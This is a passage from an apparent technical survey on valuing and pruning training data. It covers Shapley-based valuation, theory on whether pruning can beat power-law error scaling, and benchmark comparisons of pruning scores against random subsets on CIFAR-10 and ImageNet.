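Without step 3, a single shuffle of 1,000 examples takes 1,000 training runs. Stopping a quarter of the way through each shuffle gave rankings that correlated at about 0.8 with the untruncated ones. The method still takes far too much compute for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou used simple models or retrained only the last layer of a large network. In many of their experiments, they computed values for between 1,000 and 3,000 examples.

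### What the values are good at

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the Shapley values of 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a British medical database, as training data for predicting breast or skin cancer. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the most valuable patients first than when they removed patients at random, and it rose when they removed the least valuable first.

Shapley values also helped find wrong labels. Ghorbani and Zou flipped 10–20% of the labels in three datasets and inspected the examples in order of value, lowest first. They found the errors with fewer inspections than with leave-one-out, which did about as well as random inspection on two of the three datasets. In another test, they trained a skin lesion classifier on 1,155 pictures from a web search and measured the value of each on expert-labelled pictures. Dropping the pictures with negative values and weighting the rest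 by value raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.

Beta Shapley improves on this by changing the weights on subset size. Kwon and Zou point out that one more example barely changes a model that already has many, so contributions to large subsets are mostly noise. Their preferred version, Beta(16,1), puts most of the weight on small subsets. On 15 datasets with 10% of labels flipped, it scored 0.458 at finding the errors, against 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. (The measure is F1, which combines how many errors a method finds with how many of its accusations are right.)

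Kwon and Zou also trained on a quarter of each dataset. Average accuracy was 75.7% with Beta(16,1), 74.9% with Data Shapley and 72.2% with a random quarter. For the two valuation methods, they drew examples at random, favoring higher values and excluding negative ones, rather than keeping the top of the ranking. The kept set therefore retained some of the variety of a random sample.

### Values from a single training run

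Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. They split the run into its individual updates and divide the credit for each update among the examples in that batch. To a first approximation, the credit has a simple form:

credit at one step = learning rate × (example's gradient · held-out example's gradient)

An example gets credit when its gradient points the same way as the held-out gradient, because the update then lowers the held-out loss. Its value is the total credit over the training run. This takes almost no extra time, since ordinary training already computes the necessary quantities. A more accurate version takes about twice as long as normal training and adds a term for how the examples in a batch interact, which lowers the value of an example that has many copies.

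Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection that its makers had already filtered. About 16% of the texts had negative Shapley values under the more accurate version. A new model trained without these texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer iterations. This saves compute only for later models, because the values come from a full training run on the unpruned data.

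The formula assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most large models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update using past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated values by retraining under both optimisers and found almost no correlation between them (0.06). So an example's value belongs to a training method as much as to the example. Their version for Adam ran at 95% of normal training speed. They used it to prune 5,000 sentences from film reviews, then retrained a small language model to tell positive sentences from negative ones:

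| Share removed | Accuracy after removing lowest values | Random | Highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.76% | 87.04% | 85.55% |
| 20% | 87.16% | 86.81% | 86.12% |
| 30% | 86.81% | 86.01% | 84.98% |

Removing low-value sentences beat random pruning each time, but the margins were small. At 20%, the difference was about three of the 872 test sentences.

### Why the top of the ranking can be a bad set

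All these successes rely on the bottom of the ranking or on random draws weighted towards the top. Heavy pruning keeps only the top, where the Shapley value has a basic weakness.

Take a pool of three examples. A and its duplicate A' each give an accuracy of 0.60, whether alone or together, and B always adds 0.25. There are six possible orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to A' | Credit to B |
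|---|---|---|---|
| A, A', B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, B, A' | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A', A, B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A', B, A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B, A, A' | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, A', A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.25** |

Keeping the top two, A and A', gives an accuracy of 0.60. Either of the other two pairs gives 0.85, so a random pair averages 0.77.

Shapley values divide the credit for the whole pool fairly, since the duplicates together receive 0.60 and split it equally. But they don't provide a rule for choosing part of the pool. Each value averages an example's contribution over subsets of every size, including many that the pruner will never train on. Once A is in the kept set, A' adds nothing, but its Shapley value was fixed in advance and doesn't change.

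Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Beta(16,1) makes this case worse because it puts most of its weight on the first example added, so A and A' get 0.56 each and B gets 0.25. Leave-one-out happens to work here, since A and A' get zero and B gets 0.25. But if B also had a duplicate, all four examples would get zero.

### When Shapley selection works

By 2024 some studies had found that Data Shapley clearly beat random selection, and others that it did no better. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why both can be right. Its example has three clients, each holding some training data, and a test set drawn equally from three sources. In one case each client holds data from a different source, so any two clients reach an accuracy of 2/3. In another, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same two sources and client 3 holds the third.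 Clients 1 and 2 then reach 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 reach 1. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so the values can't be used to decide which pair to choose.

Their theorem generalises this. For any list of values and any two different subsets, there are two performance functions that produce exactly those values but disagree about which subset is better. Any rule that compares subsets using only the values therefore does no better than guessing in the worst case. A pool of 20 examples has more than a million subsets but only 20 values, so most of the information about how the subsets perform is lost. However, the theorem allows any performance function, and real training produces a narrower range.

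Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that Shapley selection is optimal in two cases. One is a pool that mixes clean and bad examples, where swapping a bad example for a clean one never hurts. Keeping as many examples as there are clean ones then gives the best set of that size. The other covers kept sets of any size, and requires performance to have this form:

V(S) = f(w₀ + sum of the weights w of the examples in S), with f increasing

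The rule gives each example one fixed weight and assumes that performance depends only on the total. The duplicates A and A' break this rule. A alone beats B alone, so A would need a larger weight than B. But A with B beats A with A', so B would need a larger weight than A', which has the same weight as A.

Experiments with logistic regression, a simple classifier, fit the theory. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared Shapley selection with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, Shapley selection did slightly better or worse than the random average. When they flipped many labels, it matched or beat the best of the random subsets. They measured performance on the same held-out examples they had used to compute the values. This should favour Shapley selection, which makes its weak result on clean data more telling.

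They also suggest fitting a function of the form above to the models already trained for the estimate, and checking how well it predicts their accuracy before relying on the values. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, selection tended to be better when the function fit better.

Shapley selection can also work when very few examples are kept. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), selection by Shapley values estimated from noisy data reached a 69.6% accuracy target with as little as 10% of the data, while random selection didn't reach it consistently.

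### From valuing examples to choosing sets

More recent work measures how much redundancy costs and tries to correct for it. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, treat selection as a series of choices, each depending on the last. Ranking by Shapley value amounts to pretending that performance is a plain sum over examples. They show that selection worsens as *curvature* rises. Curvature compares what an example adds last, after all the others, with what it adds alone:

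curvature = 1 − the smallest ratio, over all examples, of (gain when added last) to (gain when alone)

When curvature is 0, the examples don't overlap and the ranking is exact. In the duplicate example, A adds 0.60 on its own and nothing when added last, so curvature is 1, the maximum. Chi and colleagues instead build a fast-to-compute proxy for performance that keeps the diminishing returns, and at each step they add the example that raises it most.

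Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the exact loss for a pool made of equal-sized groups of interchangeable examples, where one example per group is enough. All examples then have the same Shapley value, so keeping the top k is the same as keeping k at random. With r groups and a large pool, the expected number of groups represented is:

r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)^k)

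For ten examples from ten groups, this gives 6.5 groups, while a method that always picks from a new group covers all ten. On real data with ten classes, Shapley selection covered 6.0 classes and the coverage method covered 9.7.

If the labels identify the groups, Bai and Zhi's remedy is to rank the examples within each class and keep the top of each. If the labels are too broad, the pruner also has to spread its choices across the feature space. On CIFAR-100 with only broad labels, doing so gave 41.9% accuracy on the detailed classes, against 24.0% for prototype scores balanced by broad label. Spreading the choices fails when the features don't separate the groups that matter, or when some examples are much worse than others. Shapley values do best in the second case.

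In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to get both benefits with a method called NASH. It calculates each training example's Shapley value separately for each held-out example. For each held-out example, it then adds up the values of the kept training examples and scores the total x as 1 − e^(−λx), which rises quickly at first and then flattens. Finally, it searches greedily for the kept set with the highest total score.

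In the duplicate example, suppose there are 100 test pictures. A and A' get the same 60 right, and B gets 25 others right. A and A' each have a value of 0.5 for each of the 60, and B has a value of 1 for each of its 25. With λ = 2, keeping both duplicates scores 51.9 and keeping A and B scores 59.5, so the method chooses the better pair. With λ below about 0.67, the curve is too close to a straight line, and the duplicates again score higher.

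In Tian and colleagues' experiments, NASH beat both Data Shapley and random selection at every size they tried, on clean data and with added label noise. Selecting 10,000 of 20,000 examples took about 53 seconds, not counting the Shapley estimates that NASH needs first. The tests used simple models and small text datasets, including some for fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B, and none of the datasets was close to the size of ImageNet.

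## Can pruning make error fall faster than a power law?

Pruning by a ranking can beat the power law only if its advantage over random pruning keeps growing as the kept set gets larger. In a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Sorscher and colleagues worked out when this happens for a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

### A teacher, a probe and a student

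The model is the perceptron, a classifier with one weight for each of N input features. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. The inputs whose total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two outputs.

The theory uses three perceptrons. The *teacher* has fixed random weights and defines the correct labels, the *probe* ranks the examples, and the *student* is the final model. The procedure is:

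1. Draw a pool of random examples, each a list of N numbers from a standard normal distribution, and label them with the teacher's answers.
2. Train the probe on the pool for very few epochs.
3. Compute each example's margin, its distance from the probe's boundary.
4. Keep the fraction r of the pool with the smallest margins.
5. Train the student from scratch on the kept set until it finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

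Student and teacher disagree only on inputs that lie between their two boundaries, so the test error depends on the angle between them:

error = angle ÷ 180°

A student 10° away from the teacher gets 5.6% of new examples wrong.

In the theory, α is the number of training examples per weight. A student with 200 weights trained on 10,000 kept examples has α = 50. Keeping a fraction r of a pool with α_pool examples per weight gives α = r × α_pool.

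Sorscher and colleagues derived the student's error with the replica method, which physicists developed to study disordered materials. To simplify one step, they replaced the trained probe with a random perceptron at a given angle from the teacher. Their formula becomes exact as the number of weights and the number of examples grow together, and simulations with only 200 weights match it closely.

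The paper defines the margin in two ways. In the main text the margin has a sign, so an example that the probe gets badly wrong counts as the hardest. The derivation ignores the sign, so the same example counts as easy and gets discarded. The two definitions agree when the probe is perfect.

### Why the power law returns

In the ideal case, where the probe matches the teacher exactly, the error without pruning is proportional to 1/α. This is a power law with ν = 1, more than twice the steepest exponent that Hestness and colleagues found on ImageNet.

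A rough argument shows where the law comes from. The students that fit all the data so far disagree with one another only in a thin wedge around the teacher's boundary. An example outside the wedge rules out none of them. The chance that a random example lands inside the wedge is roughly proportional to the current error, so by the time the error has halved, useful examples are half as common. With c as a constant:

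change in error per unit of α ≈ −c × error × error

The solution is error ≈ 1/(cα).

Keeping only the hardest fraction r of examples means keeping those in a band around the boundary. While the band is no wider than the wedge, nearly every kept example is useful, so one factor of error drops out of the formula and the error falls exponentially. But the wedge keeps shrinking while the band stays the same width. Once the wedge is much thinner than the band, most kept examples fall outside it and the error goes back to falling as 1/α. Sorscher and colleagues find that this happens at every fixed keep fraction.

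In that limit, their equations for the kept set reduce to those for the whole pool, because the discarded examples were useless. Suppose 100 random examples per weight give an error of 0.5%. The hardest tenth of a pool with 1,000 examples per weight also has 100 per weight, but it gives the whole pool's error of 0.05%. Doubling the data in both cases halves the errors to 0.25% and 0.025%. On a log-log plot, the pruned curve is ten times lower but has the same slope.

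Much the same argument applies to any model whose kept set does no better than its pool. If the pool has n examples and the kept set has m = r × n, then:

error on the kept set ≥ a × n^(−ν) = r^ν × (a × m^(−ν))

The part in brackets is the random-pruning curve, so a fixed keep fraction can lower that curve by a factor of r^ν at most. With ν = 0.488, the ImageNet top-5 exponent, keeping the best fifth can cut the error by up to 54% compared with a random set of the same size. With the language-model exponent of 0.066, the most it can cut is 10%. (A kept set can sometimes beat its pool, for instance when the pool contains wrong labels, and *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions for this.)

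To change the slope, the keep fraction has to shrink as the pool grows, so that the band of kept examples narrows along with the wedge. The lowest errors at each kept-set size form a lower envelope, which Sorscher and colleagues call the Pareto frontier. With a perfect probe, this envelope falls at least exponentially in α, but following it requires the pool to grow much faster than the kept set.

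This strategy only works when the pool is large enough. With few examples per weight, keeping the hardest ones gives a higher error than random pruning, and keeping the easiest ones is better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones determine its exact position but can lead the student to overfit if there are only a few of them. As α grows, the best examples to keep shift from easy to intermediate to hard. Sorscher and colleagues found the same shift when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with EL2N scores, and think earlier studies missed it because they started from large pools.

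### Information gained per example

Sorscher and colleagues also explain the result by how much each example narrows down the possible students. The students that correctly classify every training example fill a region in the space of possible weights, and each new example cuts part of it away. The information gain, I, is the average fall in the natural logarithm of the region's volume, measured in nats. A gain of 1 nat shrinks the volume by a factor of e, about 2.7.

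The region has N dimensions, so its volume is roughly the error raised to the power N. Adding one example per weight adds N examples, which shrink the volume by a factor of e^(NI) and therefore the error by a factor of about e^I. The logarithm of the error falls at rate I as α increases.

For random examples, the information gain per example, I, falls in proportion to 1/α, which gives the power law. At a fixed keep fraction, the gain is higher at first but eventually also falls as 1/α. If the keep fraction shrinks towards zero, the gain instead approaches 1 nat per example, so the error falls at least as fast as e^(−α).

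Suppose a student with 200 weights needs 10,000 random examples to reach 1% error. Under the power law, it needs 100,000 to reach 0.1%, or 90,000 more. If each additional example instead gave 1 nat of information, it would need about 460 more (200 × ln 10).

One nat is more than a yes-or-no label can provide if nothing about the answer influenced the choice of example. The limit in that case is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The rest comes from the ranking. A perfect probe has the teacher's boundary and picks examples right beside it, where most of the remaining students often predict the wrong label. Earlier research had shown that error can fall exponentially without a perfect probe, by choosing the examples on which a committee of students disagrees most. Sorscher and colleagues find that error falls faster than exponentially when pruning with a perfect probe, and attribute this to the information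 the probe supplies about the answer.

In their appendix, Sorscher and colleagues describe an extreme case of pruning with a perfect ranking. If the pool is infinite and every kept example lies at exactly the best margin, the student recovers the teacher perfectly from a kept set of any size. They say this has no practical consequence because it needs an infinite pool. It also needs the teacher's own margins, which are available only to someone who already has the classifier. The practical case for pruning therefore has to rest on probes that are only partly right.

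### The limit set by an imperfect probe

If the probe's boundary is tilted at an angle θ from the teacher's, the examples closest to one are not the closest to the other. Sorscher and colleagues calculate that as the keep fraction shrinks to zero, the kept examples' typical distance from the teacher's boundary settles at sin θ, compared with 1 for a random example. With a 10° tilt, that limit is about 0.17. Because stricter pruning can't bring the kept examples any closer than this, the information gained from each new example falls towards zero.

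This sets a smallest useful keep fraction. With a large pool and a 10° probe, keeping less than 24% of the pool gives no further reduction in error. With a 20° probe, the limit is 46%. Both figures are close to what one gets by choosing the band whose examples lie, on average, as far from the probe's boundary as sin θ. The same calculation gives the limits for better probes:

| Angle between probe and teacher | Probe's own test error | sin θ | Smallest useful keep fraction |
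|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.6% | 0.02 | 2.4% |
| 5° | 2.8% | 0.09 | 12% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 0.17 | 24% |
| 20° | 11.1% | 0.34 | 46% |

When the probe's angular error is small, the smallest useful keep fraction is proportional to it. The envelope falls exponentially at first, then returns to a power law once the best keep fraction reaches this limit. Beyond that point, pruning still gives a lower error than random selection, but the slope is the same. A more accurate probe delays the return to a power law, but only a perfect probe prevents it.

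The theory may be too pessimistic because it holds the probe's angle constant as the pool grows, whereas a probe trained properly on a larger pool would be more accurate. But training such a probe takes more compute, and a probe with 0.6% error has already nearly solved the task. The gain would then go mainly to other models that later train on the kept set.

The theory's main result, an exponential fall in error that continues indefinitely, requires the true margins and so depends on knowing the true model. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) go too far when they object, in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, that the theory always depends on this and covers only linear regression. The theory also covers the perceptron, which is a classifier, and its analysis of tilted probes does not assume that the true model is known.

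### Tests on image classifiers

Sorscher and colleagues tested three predictions on neural networks:

- Keeping the hardest examples helps when the pool is large and hurts when it is small.
- With a fixed keep fraction, the error eventually follows a power law with the same exponent as random pruning.
- The lower envelope falls faster than a power law.

They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and ranked the examples by EL2N. On ImageNet they trained the larger ResNet-50 and ranked by memorisation. They varied both the pool size and the keep fraction for each dataset, training 97 models on ImageNet alone. They report that all three predictions held on all three datasets.

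Another SVHN experiment tested the crossover by comparing a weak probe, trained for 4 epochs, with a strong one trained for 40. The envelope fell below a power law only with the strong probe. This is probably the most direct evidence for the theory, because only the quality of the ranking changed. The theory also implies that the 40-epoch probe would reach its own limit on a larger pool, but SVHN is too small to check this.

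Scoring SVHN with the strong probe took 400 passes over the pool, twice as many as on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, pruning by memorisation score gave the clearest sign of beating the power law. EL2N and the prototype score also showed signs of beating it, but the effect was weaker. The memorisation scores presumably came from networks that Feldman and Zhang had trained on 70% of the full ImageNet dataset. If so, even the small pools were ranked using far more data than they contained.

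For perceptrons, training time grew linearly with the number of kept examples, so error fell as fast with training time as with the number of kept examples. ResNets trained for a fixed number of epochs had similar learning curves at different keep fractions. Sorscher and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that pruning can also make error fall faster than a power law in compute. These timings don't include the time spent scoring examples.

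### How far the plots support an exponential

The perceptron plots include keep fractions down to 1%, while the network plots stop at 20%. Under the r^ν ceiling, if a kept set does no better than its pool and the keep fraction r is never below 0.2, the envelope can't fall more than a constant factor below the random-pruning curve. It may fall faster than a power law for a while as it moves from that curve toward the lower limit, but it would have to return to the old slope if the plot continued. A short steep stretch therefore doesn't show whether the error can fall exponentially at larger sizes.

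The benchmarks' fixed size adds to the problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so pruning can select the best 10,000 but has nothing to remove when all 50,000 are kept. The envelope therefore has to meet the random-pruning curve again at the full dataset size. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge that extending the envelope would require larger pools, and dashed lines in their perceptron plot show how it might continue.

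To check this more closely on SVHN, they trained another 300 models near the envelope and fitted an exponential and a power law to the results. The exponential fitted much better, so they concluded that the error falls at least exponentially. Comparing only two curves is limited evidence for that conclusion, because a power law whose constant changes partway, as the theory predicts for an imperfect probe, would also bend downwards for a while.

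The SVHN plot also depends on a subtraction. Sorscher and colleagues took a floor of 1.1 percentage points off every error to make the power law easier to see. The bend in such a curve is sensitive to the exact number. Suppose a model's error is 3.1%, then 2.1%, then 1.6%, as the dataset doubles twice. The estimated exponent for each doubling depends on the floor:

| Floor subtracted | Error above the floor | Exponent, first doubling | Exponent, second doubling |
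|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2, 1.2, 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 1.1 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | 1.8, 0.8, 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |

Depending on how much error is subtracted, the same three measurements can look like a power law that flattens, a perfect power law or one that steepens. Sorscher and colleagues subtracted the same amount from pruned and unpruned curves, so the subtraction can change whether the envelope looks exponential but not which curve has the lower error.

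Taking the lowest point from many runs also makes an envelope look slightly too good. On ImageNet, repeated runs of one setup have a standard deviation of about 0.27 percentage points, and the scaling experiment trained one model per setting. If four settings were equally good, the best result would fall about 0.28 points below the average of the four by chance. Someone using the method on new data would also have to choose the keep fraction before seeing these results.

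Finally, the plots leave out the cost of the pool. That is reasonable for a company with a large labelled archive, but much less so for a laboratory that has to pay for each new label.

In the first version of their abstract, Sorscher and colleagues claimed exponential scaling in practice as well as in theory. In later versions, including the published one, they claim only better than power-law scaling for the experiments, though the body of the published paper still says that exponential scaling is possible "both in theory and practice". The later abstracts are closer to the evidence, which shows that pruning can make error fall faster than a power law over the range tested.

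### Pruning for models that are already trained

Sorscher and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning on a tenth of CIFAR-10, chosen by EL2N, gave accuracy at least as good as fine-tuning on all 50,000 images. They present this as another case of beating the power law, and conclude that pretrained models allow much heavier pruning.

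Scoring the examples used more compute than pruning saved. The scores were averages over ten probes, each trained for two epochs on the full dataset, for a total of 20 passes over the data. Fine-tuning on all of CIFAR-10 took only 10 passes.

ResNet-50s pretrained on a pruned half of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10 did as well as, or better than, those pretrained on all of ImageNet. Much of ImageNet was therefore unnecessary for that task. The result doesn't test whether error falls faster than a power law as more data is kept.

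To test whether training on the more unusual images makes a model worse at handling distorted or oddly styled ones, Sorscher and colleagues pruned ImageNet by the prototype score and evaluated the resulting models on 17 datasets of such images. A model trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2% accuracy. Removing the easiest 30% of the training images gave 57.8%, and removing the easiest half gave 56.0%. Removing the hardest half gave 49.8%.

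### What later work has found

*PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024) reproduced the perceptron result in simulations with 200 features. With fewer than two examples per weight, pruning helped only when it discarded the hardest examples. With more than two, discarding the easiest was much better than not pruning, and the error fell exponentially.

Maroto and Frossard then repeated the experiment with adversarial training, which shifts each training example slightly in the direction that most confuses the model. A shift of 0.001 helped the student. With a shift of 0.01, some examples close to the boundary crossed it but kept their old labels, which were now wrong. Pruning made the problem worse because it concentrated the kept set near the boundary. The exponential fall disappeared, and with enough data, heavy pruning gave a higher error than no pruning. The exponential fall returned when they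 also removed every example closer to the boundary than the size of the shift.

The fix worked less well on images, whose true margins nobody knows. Maroto and Frossard adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus a million machine-generated images. Robustness in the table is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered to fool the model.

| Pictures removed | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
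| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Easiest 22% and hardest 12% | 87.13% | 58.39% |

Also removing the hardest images restored most of the robustness, but accuracy fell below that of the unpruned model. The final method keeps the low-margin images and reduces the shift for them. It reached 91.37% accuracy and 58.53% robustness.

In *Cluster-based pruning techniques for audio data* (2023), simple pruning beat random selection on sound recordings for both a tiny and a large network, while a score-based baseline did no better than random. As the training set grew, the loss curve either stopped following a power law or switched from one exponent to another. Only the first would fit an exponential fall, and the data were not enough to tell which happened.

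Ayed and Hayou argue that score-based pruning can't beat the power law. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, beating it requires the keep fraction to shrink towards zero, but Ayed and Hayou find that score-based methods generally break down at keep fractions of 30% or less. In their scaling experiments, performance dropped sharply in this range and larger datasets did little to help. If 30% is the practical limit, the r^ν ceiling implies that pruning can lower the error curve but not make it steeper. On ImageNet, that would mean at most 44% less top-5 error than a random set of the same size.

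This argument concerns methods that rank examples one at a time. Wang, Luo and colleagues choose the whole subset together and give each kept example a weight. Their method groups similar examples into clusters. Within each cluster, it finds a few examples whose weighted average, spread and higher moments match those of the whole cluster. They prove that, for smooth enough models, the loss on the weighted subset stays very close to the loss on the full dataset. If each example consists of D numbers and the kept set has m examples, the error above the floor can then fall as a stretched exponential:

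error above the floor ≈ exp(−c × m^(1/D))

This eventually falls faster than any power law, and it doesn't require a probe that already matches the truth.

In one test, a small network learned a function of two inputs from noisy examples. Training it on 1,000 weighted examples gave almost the same loss curve as training on the original 10,000, while training on a random 1,000 did not. In another test, compressing d examples to about 16√d roughly doubled the exponent. This is expected if the compression loses almost nothing, because an error proportional to d^(−ν) is also proportional to m^(−2ν) when m, the number of examples kept, grows as the square root of d. The pool therefore has to grow as the square of the kept set. Keeping 1,600 examples requires a pool of 10,000, and keeping 16,000 requires a pool of a million.

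The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. With three numbers per example, matching all moments up to the sixth takes at most 84 examples per cluster. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 pixel values, and matching only the averages and second moments could take up to 4.7 million examples, far more than the dataset contains. Wang, Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is currently too slow and memory-intensive in high dimensions, but they hope that real data has a much simpler structure, citing estimates of about 10 effective dimensions for language. Even with 10 dimensions, going from a 10-fold to a 100-fold reduction in error would take about 1,000 times more kept examples (2^10).

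For large models, the best subset may also depend on how long training lasts. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) fits scaling laws to subsets of web data of different quality and accounts for how an example loses value each time a model sees it again. A small, high-quality subset is best for a short run, but in a longer run its examples repeat more often and adding lower-quality data becomes worthwhile. An envelope that Sorscher and colleagues measured at one training length would therefore have a different shape at another.

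## How often do scores beat a random subset?

Most benchmarks of pruning scores hold the pool fixed and compare each score with a random subset of the same size. The outcome depends mostly on how much of the pool is kept. Many scores beat random selection by a point or two when most of the pool is kept, but the best-known scores often lose by ten points or more when little of it is.

### The DeepCore benchmark

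Before 2022, researchers tested their selection methods on different networks and datasets with different training recipes, so the published numbers were hard to compare. Guo and colleagues used their DeepCore library to put fifteen selection rules (counting variants) through one procedure on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the whole pool for 10 epochs, and take from it the predictions, gradients or embeddings that each rule needs.
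2. Select the same number of pictures from each of the ten classes.
3. Train a new ResNet-18 on the kept set for 200 epochs.
4. Repeat with five random seeds and average the results.

Training on the whole pool gave 95.6% accuracy. The kept sets gave the following:

| Method | 1% kept | 10% kept | 20% kept | 30% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.7% | 75.7% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 93.3% |
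| Forgetting events | 35.2% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Least confidence | 19.8% | 57.6% | 81.9% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| GraNd | 26.7% | 52.7% | 78.2% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| Graph cut | 42.8% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 87.8% | 93.2% |

The curves for forgetting, least confidence and GraNd all start below the random curve and cross it between 20% and 30% kept. Graph cut, which scores the kept set as a whole, beats random subsets up to 10% kept and trails them from 20% to 50%. Its lead at 10% is smaller than the variation between seeds, but its six-point lead at 1% is larger.

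With half the pool kept, GraNd beats random selection by 1.3 points, more than half of the 2.3 points that separate a random half from the full dataset. With a tenth kept, GraNd is 23 points worse than random. Misjudging the kept fraction at which random selection overtakes GraNd therefore risks losing far more than a good score could gain.

Guo and colleagues also selected subsets with one network and trained another on them, with four architectures in each role. When they kept 10% of the data, forgetting, GraNd and Glister (which picks examples that help on held-out data) did worse than random selection in all 48 combinations of method and network pair. Graph cut beat random selection for some networks, but it did worse on the WideResNet no matter which network selected the subset.

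Accuracy depended heavily on how long the probe trained. A tenth of CIFAR-10 chosen by forgetting events gave 72.6% accuracy when the probe trained for 2 epochs, 67.0% after 10 and 42.0% after 200, the length that Toneva and colleagues had used. Subsets chosen by GraNd gave between 52.7% and 71.3%, with the lowest accuracy at the benchmark's standard 10 epochs. Neither score reached the 75.7% of random selection at any setting.

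On ImageNet the pattern was different. These results are averages over three runs:

| Method | 1% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept | 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% | 40.1% | 52.1% | 64.1% |
| Forgetting events | 14.0% | 47.6% | 55.1% | 62.5% |
| GraNd | 18.1% | 43.5% | 49.9% | 58.0% |
| Margin score | 4.7% | 36.0% | 50.3% | 63.6% |
| Graph cut | 16.4% | 42.2% | 50.5% | 63.2% |

On ImageNet, forgetting beats random selection when 1% to 10% of the data is kept, but no method beats random selection at 30%. One percent of ImageNet is about 13 pictures per class, and the models compared at that size misclassify more than four pictures in five. The lead at 5% is stronger evidence, since it exceeds seven points. Guo and colleagues warn that their findings may change with other settings. Their ImageNet test also includes nothing between 30% and the full dataset, the range where scores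 had done best on CIFAR-10.

### Keeping most of ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues covered that missing range in the same year. They compared eight scores that need labels: two versions of EL2N, two versions of an influence score, memorisation, forgetting, and two measures of disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Researchers had previously tested only one of the eight for pruning ImageNet. Sorscher and colleagues also added two prototype scores of their own. For each score, they kept the hardest pictures, between 60% and 95% of the dataset, trained on them, and measured top-5 accuracy.

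Most of the scores beat random selection, but only a few matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset after a fifth of the data was removed. The conclusion in the paper's abstract is harsher, that most existing metrics "scale poorly to ImageNet". Both judgments are fair, since the first compares the scores with a random subset and the abstract compares them with the full dataset.

Memorisation was the strongest of the older scores, but a much simpler rule largely matched it. This rule keeps the pictures whose embeddings are furthest from their class average. The label-free prototype score matched or beat memorisation when at least 70–80% of the data was kept, but did worse when less was kept.

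Every score left the classes less balanced than random selection did, because hard pictures are more common in some classes than in others. This imbalance lowered accuracy, and Sorscher and colleagues found it essential to correct for it. They partially corrected it with a balancing ratio of 50% in all their ImageNet experiments, while Guo and colleagues had balanced the classes completely. The published wins over random subsets therefore came from a score combined with a balancing rule.

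The possible gains in this range are small. Under the power law that fits their random subsets, a random 80% of ImageNet should give a top-5 error of about 10.2%, against 9.15% for the whole dataset. A score that matches the full dataset's error at 80% kept therefore beats a random subset by about one point. At 95% kept, the most it could gain is about 0.2 points, less than the usual variation between runs of one setup (0.27 points). Many of the plots show a single run for each setting, so the results near 95% can't distinguish a good score from a lucky run.

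Together, the two studies suggest that on ImageNet most scores fall behind random selection somewhere between 60% and 30% kept.

### Counting the wins in newer tables

*UNSEEN* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with ten earlier ones on three datasets, averaging five runs. The table below counts how many methods have a higher average accuracy than random selection in *UNSEEN* and in DeepCore. The count excludes UNSEEN's own method and includes differences as small as a tenth of a point.

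| Benchmark | 10% kept | 30% kept | 50% kept | 60–70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | – | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues | – | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet, Guo and colleagues | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| ImageNet, Xu and colleagues | – | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

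(The last column is 60% for Guo and colleagues and 70% for Xu and colleagues.)

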